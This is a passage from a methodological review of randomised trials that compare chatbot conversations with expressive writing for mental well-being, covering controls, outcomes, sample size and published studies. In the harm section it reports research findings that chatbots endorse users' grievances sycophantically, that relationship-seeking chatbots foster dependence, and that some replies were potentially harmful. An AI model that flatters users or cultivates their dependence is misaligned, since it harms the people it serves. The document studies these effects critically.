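If people in the writing group use chatbots outside the trial, the measured effect of replies can shrink. For example, if the true effect is 2 points and a fifth of the group get the full benefit of replies elsewhere, the measured effect will be about 1.6 points.

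The main analysis should include people who fail these checks, because excluding them can make the groups less alike. Vowels and colleagues, for example, left out participants who did not complete their conversation with the chatbot or could not launch it. The checks are more useful for judging whether the trial made the intended comparison.

### Describing the control in print

Published trials often give little detail about their controls. *Blinding and sham control methods in trials*, a review of trials of physical, psychological and self-management treatments for pain, found that only about a third gave the reasoning behind the control.

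*TIDieR-Placebo* (Howick, Webster and colleagues, 2020) is a 13-item checklist for improving how trials report placebo and sham controls. It covers the control's name, rationale, materials, procedures, providers, method of delivery, setting, amount, and any tailoring or changes. The remaining items cover how closely people followed the instructions and whether blinding worked. Researchers describe the treatment and the control side by side so readers can see how they differ.

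Howick and colleagues recommend the checklist even when it is unclear whether a control counts as a placebo, as is often the case with writing. Hohenschurz-Schmidt and colleagues added several items, including how the researchers developed the control, what participants expected and whether anyone dropped out because of the control. A chatbot trial should also publish the exact prompts, pictures of both screens, the model's name and version, and any hidden instructions.

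### A worked example

Suppose researchers want to know whether discussing a personal problem with a general-purpose chatbot for 20 minutes helps more than writing about it. They use one version of the chatbot throughout, with no special instructions and no memory of earlier conversations. Participants use an account the researchers provide, because their own accounts might already contain information about the problem.

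The advertisement offers "20 minutes to work through something that is bothering you". Everyone answers the same safety questions, and people at risk get contact details for support instead of entering the trial. The others read this instruction:

"Think of a personal problem that has upset you in the past two weeks and still bothers you. Please don't choose the most traumatic experience of your life. Describe the problem in one sentence."

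They then rate how upset they are, complete the other questionnaires and say whether they would rather use a chatbot or write. Software randomly assigns them within each preference group. The chatbot and writing groups then see the following screens.

| Screen | Chatbot group | Writing group |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | "You will spend 20 minutes describing your problem to an AI chatbot, which will reply. Many people find that talking a problem through helps them see it more clearly." | "You will spend 20 minutes describing your problem on a private page, which will not reply. Many people find that writing a problem out helps them see it more clearly." |
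| Expectancy | The six questions, about "using the chatbot" | The six questions, about "writing on the page" |
| Opening prompt | "What happened, how do you feel about it, and what is hardest about it? Write freely, and don't worry about spelling." | The same |
| Main screen | Text box, clock, help link and a button for stopping early; replies appear above the box | The same box, clock, link and button; the person's own text stays above the box |
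| If people run out of things to say | A fixed line on the screen: "Add anything else that comes to mind about the problem." | The same |
| End | Questionnaires and a list of support services | The same |

Both groups read the same privacy notice before they begin. It tells them that software will count their words and that two researchers may read their text after removing names. The notice must also be true of the chatbot, so the researchers need an agreement with the chatbot company about what it stores.

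The control is a blank page because the trial tests whether people need a chatbot at all. The line inviting participants to add anything else is on the screen from start to finish in both groups, so it is part of the shared instructions rather than a follow-up question.

Before the trial, the researchers test the explanations on 200 people and have a few dozen others complete the whole session. They also decide what counts as an adequate writing session, such as at least 15 minutes of activity and 150 words, with at least four fifths of the sentences about the problem. If fewer than four in five writers in the pilot meet this standard, the researchers should find out why and improve the page before starting the trial. Writers who fall short during the trial stay in the main analysis.

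## Choosing outcomes, follow-up times and sample size

A chatbot may improve people's mood more than writing does without making them any less depressed or lonely. Researchers therefore have to decide before the trial starts which outcome matters most and when to measure it. They also need many more participants than they would with a waitlist control, because the added effect of the chatbot's replies is likely to be smaller than its total effect compared with doing nothing.

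### Five kinds of outcome

| Outcome | A typical question | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood | How do you feel right now? | Whether the feeling lasts |
| Symptoms | Over the past two weeks, how often have you felt hopeless? | Distress about one particular problem |
| Loneliness | How often do you feel left out? | Relief that has nothing to do with other people |
| Functioning | On how many days did the problem keep you from sleeping, working or seeing friends? | Distress that people carry on in spite of |
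| Satisfaction | Would you recommend this to a friend? | Whether the person is any better |

The main outcome should fit the reason people took part. In the worked example, everyone chose a problem that was upsetting them, so the natural choice is how upset they are about it later. One 20-minute session is less likely to change a general depression score, and many participants will have few symptoms to begin with.

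A trial that measures only mood after each chat can find a benefit that does not appear in later measures of emotional or social health. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to versions that tried more or less hard to form a relationship with the user. People felt better straight after talking to the relationship-seeking versions than after talking to the more distant ones, by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but this difference shrank over the month. At the end, the two kinds of chatbot did not differ in their effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection).

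Researchers should also report each outcome separately, because a single combined score can hide differences between them. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial with students, for example, the treatment mainly increased positive feelings. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but faster in the treatment group.

### Why empathy ratings can't show an added effect

Many chatbot trials ask users how empathic the chatbot was, or measure the therapeutic alliance, which is the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on what they are doing. People who write on a blank page can't rate empathy because nothing responds to them. In *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a pilot trial with Afghan women, only the two chatbot groups completed an empathy questionnaire. Their ratings could help compare the chatbots with each other, but not with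 the waitlist.

Giving everyone the questionnaire does not solve the problem. Menzel and colleagues asked their survey-only group to rate the app's empathy too, but an app that only asks survey questions has little chance to be empathic. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* describes a trial in which a chatbot called XiaoE scored higher on alliance than an e-book, a difference that was close to guaranteed.

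Researchers can ask both groups how alone they feel with their problem instead of asking them to rate empathy, because the writing group received no replies to rate. Empathy ratings are still useful in the chatbot group for checking that the replies came across as intended.

### Measuring harm

Few trials measure harm as carefully as benefit. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, a review of 37 studies with young people, found that only 12 described how they assessed adverse events. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* found two studies with a formal monitoring process and none that defined an adverse event.

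The simplest measure is how many people get worse. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to spend 20 minutes discussing either a personal problem or their hobbies with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, about 6 to 8% had clearly worse depression or anxiety scores, or had crossed the threshold for likely illness. The rates were similar for both topics. Without the hobby group, readers could easily have blamed the advice for the worsening.

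Trials designed to measure average benefit are poor at detecting harm to a few people. If 7% of people in the writing group get worse, a trial with 393 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if about 13% of chatbot users get worse. Rare events are even harder to detect. If none of the 393 chatbot users has a suicidal crisis, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 130.

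To measure dependence, Kirk and colleagues asked people how sad they felt when conversations ended, whether they wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and whether they would seek AI companionship in future. They also let people say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, which took extra time, and 44% did. Over the month, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one.

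A writing group can't answer most of those questions, but both groups can say whom they would turn to with their next personal problem and how much time they spend with other people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week trial that measured each week how much people preferred AI advice to human advice. Its no-AI group completed only the first and last surveys, so the weekly results in between can't be compared with that group's. A writing group should answer every survey that the chatbot group does.

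**Rumination.** An agreeable chatbot may encourage people to keep going over a grievance. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 9,000 replies by GPT-5.6, a later OpenAI model, to Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. When told to reply as a close friend, the model endorsed the writer's view of events more and offered fewer new interpretations. Telling it to reply as a therapist had the opposite effect.

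Ordinary readers rated the two kinds of reply about equally helpful. They noticed only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters both marked. Chi and colleagues compare such replies to co-rumination, in which friends support each other but keep returning to what is wrong. They did not measure how the replies affected anyone's mood, so the harm is plausible but unproven.

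A trial with a writing control could ask both groups how often they went over the problem in the following days. Trained raters could also mark how often the chatbot endorsed the user's account. They would need clear rules, because two trained raters agreed only modestly about endorsement (a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Participants may mention suicide or violence at home without getting help. To measure this missed risk, staff who were not involved in the live monitoring can read all the text from both groups, count the people who seemed to be in danger, and check how many of them the trial's safety procedures had identified. Checking the chatbot's replies for harmful advice is a separate task, because a reply can contain no bad advice and still ignore a hint that the user is in danger. Luettgau and colleagues checked replies with software that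 blocked suspect messages, and estimated that 22 of their 2,302 participants would otherwise have seen at least one potentially harmful reply.

### When to measure

Measuring distress only at the end of the session can favour the chatbot, because mood often dips after writing and the benefits tend to come later. A chatbot can also end the session with reassurance, while someone writing alone may still be describing the most upsetting part when time runs out. Suppose that by the end of the session distress has fallen by 2 points in the chatbot group and risen by 1 point in the writing group, but two weeks later it is 6 points below where it started in both groups. The first measurement would show a 3-point advantage for the chatbot that is gone two weeks later.

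Talking to a chatbot can lower mood too. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who had just discussed a personal problem reported slightly lower well-being than people who had discussed hobbies. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up. If the researchers had measured well-being only on the first day, they might have concluded that the advice was harmful.

Measuring only months later can miss a faster recovery. In the breakup trial, for example, the control group had made up about half the gap within a month. If a depression questionnaire asks about the past two weeks and participants complete it one week after the session, their answers also cover the week before the session.

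For a single session, the following schedule would deal with most of these problems.

| Time | What both groups complete | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One week before | All the questionnaires | People tend to report more distress the first time they answer |
| Just before the session | Mood, distress about the problem, symptoms, loneliness and functioning | These are the starting scores |
| Straight after | Mood and satisfaction | These record any dip or lift, but are not the main result |
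| Two weeks after | Distress about the problem (the main outcome), symptoms, loneliness, functioning and rumination | The dip has passed, and two-week questionnaires cover only the time since the session |
| Three months after | The same questionnaires, plus whom people would turn to next | Benefits may fade, and new habits may form |

Trials of chatbots meant for regular use should measure both immediate and longer-term changes. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a four-week study of a chatbot for stress, participants chatted every two days, rated their mood before and after each chat, and completed a longer stress questionnaire after every fourth chat. Trials should also follow participants after access ends. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* included a survey four weeks after its final interview, which can help show how people manage without the daily chats.

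### How many people the trial needs

Even if the chatbot and writing work equally well, the two groups' averages will differ by chance. The typical size of this difference, called the standard error, is √(2/n) standard deviations when each group has n people.

By the usual 5% standard, a difference is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Researchers also want enough power, meaning a high chance of a significant result if the effect is real. For 80% power, the true difference d has to be a further 0.842 standard errors from zero:

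d = (1.96 + 0.842) × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.842)² / d²

| True difference (d) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 63 |
| 0.35 | 129 |
| 0.20 | 393 |
| 0.15 | 698 |

Suppose a chatbot beats a waitlist by 0.35 standard deviations, and writing without replies accounts for 0.15 of that. A waitlist trial needs 129 people per group. A trial with a writing control has to detect the remaining 0.20, which takes 393 per group, about three times as many.

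If the researchers kept to 129 participants per group, they would have only a 36% chance of a significant result. Any significant difference in the chatbot's favour would also exaggerate the effect, because it would have to be at least about 0.24, and the true difference is 0.20.

Menzel and colleagues planned to detect a difference of 0.30 and set a recruitment target of 220. The formula gives 175 per group, or 350 in all, before allowing for dropout. The trial still found a significant result because the difference from the survey-only group was much larger than planned. With the 171 people who completed the second questionnaire, a comparison with writing could have reliably detected only an added effect of about 0.43 or more.

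Researchers also need to check which standard deviation an effect size uses. The breakup trial's effect size of 0.70 comes from dividing the difference by the standard deviation of individual changes in score. Starting scores varied more, with a standard deviation of about 11 points, and dividing by that instead gives 0.51. Someone who planned a new trial around 0.70 but calculated its effect size using the standard deviation of starting scores would recruit too few people.

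#### Starting scores and dropout

Adjusting for starting scores can reduce the number of people a trial needs. People who are very upset before the session tend to be more upset afterwards, and accounting for this removes some of the random variation. If the correlation between starting and final scores is r, the trial needs about 1 − r² times as many people, so a correlation of 0.6 reduces the 393 to 252.

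Dropout further increases the number of people to recruit. In the breakup trial, 32.7% of participants did not complete the second questionnaire. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit 584 people per group to end up with 393, or about 375 to end up with 252. Better follow-up can greatly reduce the number needed, and Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants.

### Testing whether two groups are equivalent

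If the chatbot does not do significantly better than writing, its replies may add nothing, or the trial may have been too small to detect a benefit. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of these claims rested only on a nonsignificant result.

A trial can show that the difference between groups is smaller than an equivalence margin, though not that it is exactly zero. Researchers set this margin in advance as the largest difference that would still be too small to matter. Lakens recommends two one-sided tests. With a margin of 0.2, the first tests whether the data rule out the chatbot being better by 0.2 or more, and the second tests whether they rule out it being worse by 0.2 or more. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researchers can call the groups equivalent. This happens when the whole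 90% confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

The sample-size formula is similar, with M for the margin:

n = 2(1.645 + 1.282)² / M²

A trial needs about 429 people per group to show equivalence within a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, if the true difference is zero. This assumes two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, and an 80% chance that both succeed. If the chatbot is really better by 0.05 standard deviations, that chance falls to about 69% with the same number of people.

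With 429 people per group, an observed difference of 0.05 would have a 90% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.16, so the groups would be equivalent. A difference of 0.12 would have an interval from 0.01 to 0.23, which crosses the margin. It would not be significantly different from zero either, because that test uses the wider 95% interval, so the result would be inconclusive. In a very large trial, a difference can be significant even when the groups are equivalent, meaning it is real but too small to matter.

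A health service may only want to know whether the chatbot is better by enough to justify buying it. It can then use just the test for an advantage of 0.2 or more, which requires about 310 people per group.

### Choosing the margin

The choice of margin can determine whether two conditions count as equivalent. Chi and colleagues set a margin of 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 4 when they compared how desirable people found the friend and therapist replies. The ratings were equivalent with that margin, but would not have been with a margin of 0.4.

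One guide is the smallest change that patients notice. In *How much change is enough?*, Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022) followed 400 British patients who had recently reported depression to their doctors. Those with moderate symptoms were more likely to say they felt better than to say they felt the same once their score had dropped by about 1.7 points on a 27-point depression questionnaire. If scores in a trial have a standard deviation of 6 points, a 1.7-point drop is a standardised effect of about 0.28. Kounali and colleagues add that people with mild symptoms are unlikely to notice a benefit of the same size, which matters for trials about everyday problems.

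These figures describe changes within one person, while a trial measures a difference between group averages, which can be small even when some users improve noticeably. In *What is the threshold for a clinically relevant effect?*, Cuijpers, Turner and colleagues (2014) used noticeable change to propose a tentative threshold effect size of 0.24 for depression treatments. *One (effect) size does not fit at all* criticises a much higher proposed threshold of 0.875, which most treatments in psychiatry and general medicine would fail, including antidepressants, which beat a placebo by about 0.3.

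Whether a benefit is worthwhile also depends on what people give up to get it. Sahker, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the smallest worthwhile difference of recommended psychotherapies for depression*, asked people how much better than no treatment therapy would have to be to justify its burdens. Among untreated people with moderate to severe symptoms who were willing to consider therapy, the typical answer was that therapy would have to help 20 more people in every 100 improve substantially. If 30 in 100 would improve without treatment, that is an effect size of about 0.47. A chatbot takes less time and money than therapy, so people might accept a smaller benefit from it.

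Researchers can base the margin on cost. Suppose a health service would pay up to £20 per patient for each 0.1 standard deviations of improvement. A chatbot that costs £30 more per patient than a writing page would have to add at least 0.15 standard deviations to be worth buying. The margin should then be 0.15, which requires 762 people per group. If the chatbot cost £60 more, the margin would be 0.30 and the trial would need 191 people per group.

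An equivalence margin of 0.2 is reasonable for many trials, but it is larger than the average benefit of expressive writing over neutral-topic writing. If a chatbot's replies added 0.15, they could double that benefit and still count as making no meaningful difference. That standard would be too strict for a free chatbot.

When researchers have no other basis for choosing the equivalence margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect they have the resources to test. With 100 people per group, that is about 0.41 standard deviations. Such a trial could miss an effect larger than that of antidepressants over placebo, so a finding of equivalence would not show that the chatbot's replies are useless.

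### Analysing the results

Comparing only the people who finish can make equally effective treatments look different. Suppose 100 people use the chatbot and 100 write, and both groups improve by an average of 5 points. In the chatbot group, 20 people find the replies irritating, don't improve at all and stop answering questionnaires. The other 80 improved by an average of 6.25 points, so the chatbot looks 1.25 points better than it is.

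The main analysis should therefore compare everyone in the groups they were assigned to, and staff should try to get final scores even from people who abandoned the session. For those who never answer, a statistical model can use their earlier scores, as in the breakup trial. Such models assume that these people fare about as well as similar people who answered.

Researchers can test how much a result depends on that assumption. About 35% of the breakup chatbot's users had no second score. The chatbot's advantage would vanish only if those users had worsened by nearly 7 points on average while the rest of their group improved by 9, which seems unlikely. But in a trial that found an added effect of 0.2 standard deviations with a third of its chatbot users missing, the effect would vanish if the missing users had done just 0.6 standard deviations worse than those who stayed.

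Similar dropout rates are only partly reassuring, because irritated people may leave one group and bored people the other. Later follow-ups can add to the problem. Menzel and colleagues contacted people for the one-month questionnaire only if they had finished the first day's tasks, which left out 27 of the 121 chatbot users and 24 of the 133 controls. The remaining groups may have been less alike than the groups originally randomised.

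Testing many outcomes raises the chance of a false positive. If a chatbot has no effect on ten unrelated outcomes, at least one still has a 40% chance of being significant at the 5% level. Naming one main outcome avoids this problem, and researchers can apply a stricter standard to the rest. Kirk and colleagues used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones, and they combined their questionnaires into two scores.

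Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before seeing the data, stops researchers from choosing whichever outcome or analysis looks best. The plan should specify the main outcome and its timing, the equivalence margin, the adjustment for starting scores and the treatment of missing answers. Researchers can still run other analyses if they report them as exploratory. Menzel and colleagues preregistered the seven-day outcome and labelled the one-month result exploratory.

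### What mediation analysis can show

Researchers often also want to know how a chatbot helped. Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, such as a sudden insight. Suppose 50% of chatbot users and 20% of writers report an insight, and people with an insight improve by 5 points more than others in the same group. Multiplying the difference in insight rates by the difference in improvement gives 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points, the part of the chatbot's added effect that seems to come from insight.

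Random assignment made the groups alike, so the chatbot probably caused the first difference, the extra insights. The second difference is only a correlation. People who were already recovering may have insights more easily, and if that explains half of the 5 points, the part due to insight falls to 0.75.

Luettgau and colleagues also found that people who followed the chatbot's advice about their problems improved more than those who did not, but people who followed advice about their hobbies had at least as large an advantage. The greater improvement therefore does not show that the advice about problems worked. Perhaps people who act on suggestions are more motivated, or more inclined to report that they feel better.

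*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, twice, about a year apart, and concluded that companionship with AI predicts lower well-being through less contact with people. Without random assignment, it is uncertain whether AI companionship reduces contact with people and whether reduced contact lowers well-being. Becoming lonelier could also lead people to use the chatbot more. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants returned for the second survey, and the statistical correction for dropout depends on assumptions about why people left.

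To test whether reframing helps, researchers could vary it directly by randomly assigning some users to a chatbot that offers new interpretations and others to one that only comforts them. If the first group had more insights and improved more, that would be better evidence for reframing than a mediation analysis, though the chatbots might also differ in other ways, such as how much they get people to write.

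## Trials that compared a chatbot with writing

In the few trials that have compared a language-model chatbot with writing, people usually felt better immediately after chatting than after writing. After two weeks, the chatbot's users were generally no better off than the writers. Only one of these trials came close to using an inert writing control. In the others, the writers either did a therapeutic exercise, which left less room for the chatbot to do better, or wrote so little that the comparison could easily favour the chatbot.

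### One session about a relationship problem

Vowels and colleagues tested Amanda, the relationship chatbot, in July 2024. They used Prolific to recruit people who had a partner and a specific relationship problem, and randomly assigned them to one session with the chatbot or to a set of writing tasks. The analysis covers 130 people in the chatbot group and 128 in the writing group, and 240 of them answered a follow-up survey two weeks later.

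Amanda runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers instructed it to act as a relationship therapist, reflect what the user had said, validate feelings, ask one question at a time, and give no advice during the first ten exchanges. The conversations averaged 27 interactions.

The writing group did the reappraisal exercise described earlier, in which people look at a recent disagreement as a neutral observer would. They also wrote about what makes it hard to take that view during an argument, and how they could manage it over the next two weeks.

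The researchers predicted that both groups would improve and that the chatbot group would improve more. Both groups improved on every outcome but one of the 14, confidence in the relationship's future, which was already near the top of its scale. The predicted advantage for the chatbot mostly did not appear in the averages.

| Outcome | Group | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
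| Distress about the problem (lower is better) | Chatbot | 3.92 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| | Writing | 3.50 | 3.37 | 2.82 |
| Communication about the problem | Chatbot | 4.63 | 5.09 | 5.30 |
| | Writing | 4.62 | 5.09 | 5.33 |
| Relationship satisfaction | Chatbot | 15.89 | 16.30 | 16.46 |
| | Writing | 16.58 | 16.75 | 16.95 |
| Well-being | Chatbot | 4.08 | 4.11 | 4.30 |
| | Writing | 4.14 | 4.15 | 4.32 |

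Over the two weeks, distress about the problem fell by 0.72 points in the chatbot group and 0.68 in the writing group. Vowels and colleagues report that the writing group was less distressed overall, but that group was also less distressed before the session, so the writing can't be the reason.

The groups changed differently on one of the 14 outcomes. Straight after the session, chatbot users were less likely than writers to say that they withdraw when their partner raises a problem, but by two weeks the difference was no longer significant. Participants' behaviour in arguments can't have changed during half an hour at a computer, so their answers probably reflect how they saw themselves at that moment. The difference could also be due to chance. If the outcomes were unrelated and the two activities worked equally well, at least one significant difference would still appear about half the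 time.

The rest of the published averages show a faint pattern. Right after the session, the chatbot group had changed slightly more for the better on every outcome except communication about the problem, and its average lead was about 0.1 standard deviations. Two weeks later, it was ahead on eight outcomes and behind on six, with an average lead of 0.02. These 14 outcomes overlap a good deal, so they provide far fewer than 14 separate pieces of evidence. Still, if the replies helped people slightly, the benefit had gone within two weeks.

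#### How much the Amanda trial could detect

Vowels and colleagues call the two activities "comparably effective", but their data don't support a claim that strong. At two weeks, the difference in well-being was −0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.27 to 0.23. The chatbot could therefore be better or worse than writing by more than 0.15, the difference between expressive writing and neutral-topic writing. The 90% interval runs from −0.23 to 0.19, so the result narrowly fails an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2.

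The trial's sample-size calculation is confusing because it describes η² = 0.1 as "a small effect size", while elsewhere the paper gives 0.01 as small, 0.06 as medium and 0.14 as large. η² (eta squared) is the share of the variation in an outcome that a factor accounts for. For two equal groups, an η² of 0.1 is equivalent to a d of 0.67, and 0.01 is equivalent to 0.20. Taken literally, the stated figure would mean that the researchers had planned to detect only a substantial difference.

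This is probably a notation error. The calculation gives 214 participants, as the usual method does for f = 0.1, a different measure that corresponds to an η² of about 0.01. That method is designed to detect any difference in how the two groups change across three surveys, and it assumes that each person's answers are fairly consistent between surveys. A plain comparison of the groups at two weeks is less sensitive, and with 240 people it would detect a true difference of 0.2 only about a third of the time.

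The analysis also leaves out 61 of the 319 people who started the survey, some because they had trouble with the chatbot. People in the writing group had no chatbot to launch, so these exclusions could remove different kinds of people from the two groups. Vowels and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may overestimate how well the activities work.

A more serious limitation of the Amanda trial is that it had no untreated group. Distress fell by about 0.43 standard deviations in its two groups combined. In the breakup trial, people who only filled in surveys improved by about a third of a standard deviation in one week. The participants in the two trials had different problems, but the comparison shows that much of the improvement in both Amanda trial groups could have happened anyway.

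#### A demanding control with a different topic

Because the reappraisal exercise is a competing treatment, the trial does not measure how much a chatbot's replies add to ordinary writing. The two groups may also have worked on different problems. Chatbot users discussed the relationship problem they had named when they signed up, while the writers described their worst recent disagreement. A writer whose named problem was whether to have children might therefore have written about a quarrel over the dishes. Several of the outcome questions were about the named problem, which should have favoured the chatbot. The difference in time should also have favoured it, because the chat was meant to last 20 to 30 minutes and the four writing tasks took between 12 and 20.

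Participants had little room to improve, which would shrink any difference between the groups. Most were happy with their relationships, and they had joined a paid study instead of seeking help.

Participants rated Amanda highly for making them feel listened to (4.30 out of 5) and for therapeutic alliance (4.75 out of 6), but lower for giving them new insights or perspectives (3.64 out of 5). Earlier research on replies found that a new interpretation improved mood but sympathy did not, so a chatbot that listens well but offers few new perspectives might be expected to add little.

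### The same exercise on a worksheet

A fairer test of conversation would give both groups the same technique, as Kian, Zong and colleagues (2026) did with 38 university students in *LLM-powered socially assistive robot-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy exercises*. For 15 days the students practised two exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy at home, one for questioning negative thoughts and one for finding ways to cope with a problem. They had to do an exercise on each of the first eight days, and the exercises were optional after that.

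Twelve students typed their answers into a worksheet that had all the questions on one web page. Another 12 typed to a chatbot that led them through the exercise using GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The remaining 14 also typed, but a small robot with a crocheted cover spoke the model's replies aloud. A session took about half an hour, including questionnaires.

The results depended on when the researchers measured them. Straight after a session, students in the chatbot group scored 6.7 points lower on an anxiety questionnaire than students in the worksheet group, after adjustment for their anxiety beforehand. Students in the robot group scored 6.3 points lower than the worksheet group. Both differences were larger among students who were generally more anxious.

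Over the whole study, the worksheet group improved the most. Its average score on a 45-item questionnaire about psychological distress fell from 64.1 to 46.3. The robot group's score fell from 67.4 to 58.6, and the chatbot group's fell by about 2 points, which was not significant.

A significant fall in one group and not in another does not prove that the groups differ. A rough calculation from the published figures gives the worksheet a 16-point advantage over the chatbot, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 32. The interval barely excludes zero, and the chatbot group had less room to fall because it started at 53.5. Its members were also much less anxious than the others on the first day. With a dozen people in a group, a few unusually calm students can cause such an imbalance.

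The robot results are another reason for caution. The robot used the same model and instructions as the chatbot, yet distress fell significantly only in the robot group. The robot's physical presence may have helped, or the difference may be noise, in which case the worksheet's lead may be noise too.

Kian and colleagues' design is still worth repeating on a larger scale. The worksheet used the same technique as the conversation, and everyone typed, so the groups differed mainly in whether participants received replies.

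### Ten minutes of venting

Of these trials, *AI as your ally* (Hu, Chua and colleagues, 2025) had the writing condition that most resembles an inert writing control. Each of 150 students in Singapore did two 10-minute sessions a week apart, in random order. In one session they described a frustrating experience to My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, and in the other they wrote about one in a Word document.

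The students reported less anger, frustration and fear after chatting than after writing. *When No One's Around to Listen*, an article from Hu's university, SMU, reports no significant difference in sadness or stress. Chatting also did not make the students feel significantly less lonely or better supported.

In a crossover trial, everyone tries both activities. This design needs far fewer people than an ordinary two-group trial because each person is compared with themselves, so lasting differences between people cancel out. If students' answers in the two sessions had a correlation of 0.5, this trial of 150 people was about as precise as a two-group trial of 600 and could reliably detect a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations. The lack of a difference in sadness or loneliness is therefore somewhat more informative than the same result from a small two-group trial, but it does not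 prove that the two activities are equivalent.

The main risk in a crossover trial is that the first session affects the second. A student who has already written about a quarrel may find it less upsetting to discuss a week later. Randomising the order should keep this effect from favouring either the chatbot or the document on average.

The two activities were well matched in that both lasted 10 minutes and dealt with the student's own frustration. But Dolan (2024), in *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests*, reports that the researchers told students to chat as if they were texting a friend. People may complain more casually to a friend than in a document, and some of the benefit could come from that. Telling the writing group to "write as if you were texting a friend" would remove this difference.

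The timing of the surveys matters more, because Dolan describes surveys after each session but none just before it. Since everyone did both activities in random order, their moods beforehand should have been about equal, so the difference afterwards is evidence in the chatbot's favour. But the chatbot may have calmed people down, or writing may have upset them, as expressive writing often does for an hour or two. If writing only lowered their mood briefly, the students might have felt the same by bedtime whichever activity they had done.

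SMU reports that the researchers credit the chatbot's immediate, personal replies, which they think made students feel heard. That doesn't fit well with the finding on support, since people who feel heard would usually feel better supported too. Dolan notes that students tended to recall events that had made them angry or agitated, so the finding on sadness may simply reflect that they had little sadness to relieve.

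### Happier after five minutes than after one

Heffner and colleagues found a larger immediate benefit, but their comparison is weaker. They asked 334 people to have three conversations with GPT-4 and 193 others to write short journal entries. After each conversation or entry, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Chatbot users' ratings were about half a standard deviation higher on average, and the difference was significant for nine of the twelve topics.

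The chatbot's advantage over journaling was largest for unpleasant topics. Heffner and colleagues ranked the topics by how happy the journal writers felt afterwards, from gratitude at the top to hurt feelings at the bottom. The advantage grew by an average of 1.4 points with each step down the list.

Their analysis of the conversations suggests how this might happen. Another copy of GPT-4 rated the emotional tone of every message. The chatbot's tone was more positive than the user's in 90% of cases, though it also rose and fell with the user's mood. Users' messages became more positive over the conversation when the topic was unpleasant, and slightly less positive when it was pleasant. The chatbot's previous message also predicted the tone of the user's next message better when the topic was unpleasant.

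The chatbot may have cheered people up by leading them towards a brighter view, but writing for longer might have had the same effect. People who write about something bad for five minutes may also start with the worst of it and move on to how they coped. The journal writers spent only about a minute on each topic, and the chatbot's users were just beginning to improve at that point.

Heffner and colleagues also recruited the two groups as separate samples. They chose topics at random, but they do not describe randomly assigning people to the chatbot or the journal. Chatbot users were on average 45 years old and 43% were women, compared with 37 years and 62% for the journal writers. The advantage remained after adjusting for age, gender, education and depression, but the samples may have differed in ways the adjustment did not cover.

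Before they began, the journal writers completed eleven questionnaires about their happiness and well-being, while the chatbot users answered a much shorter set of questions. Completing so many questionnaires may have left the journal writers less in the mood to enjoy the writing. The researchers also excluded 48 of the 382 people who started the chatbot study, including people who had not completed all three conversations, but only 7 of the 200 journal writers.

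Heffner and colleagues did not follow up with participants, and they interpret the result cautiously. They suggest a chatbot that steers people towards positive subjects might even distract them from working through the problem.

### Two weeks of daily chats

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial at the university that tested the effects of talking to a sympathetic chatbot every day, which a single conversation can't show. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. One group chatted with Sam, a chatbot designed to act as a caring friend. Another texted a fellow first-year student they did not know. The third wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

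Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. But according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups, compared with about 9% among students who texted each other.

The journal was a very weak control. Students sent Sam, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, eight to ten messages a day, while the writers produced one sentence. The writers described their day rather than a problem, which is closer to neutral-topic writing than to an inert writing control. Sam's advantage in mood could therefore come from its replies, the extra time, or the students having said more.

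The one-sentence journal was a weak control, which makes the loneliness result more informative. If a chatbot beats such a journal, the reason may only be that the journal required so little of people. But this chatbot didn't beat it on loneliness, despite the additional time and attention, and an overly strong control can't explain that. The chatbot and everything that came with it seem to have done little for loneliness. However, with about 100 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

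The texting group's results also show that loneliness could change measurably within two weeks. Vowels and colleagues had no such group, so when their chatbot and writing groups improved equally, it was harder to know what their questionnaires could detect.

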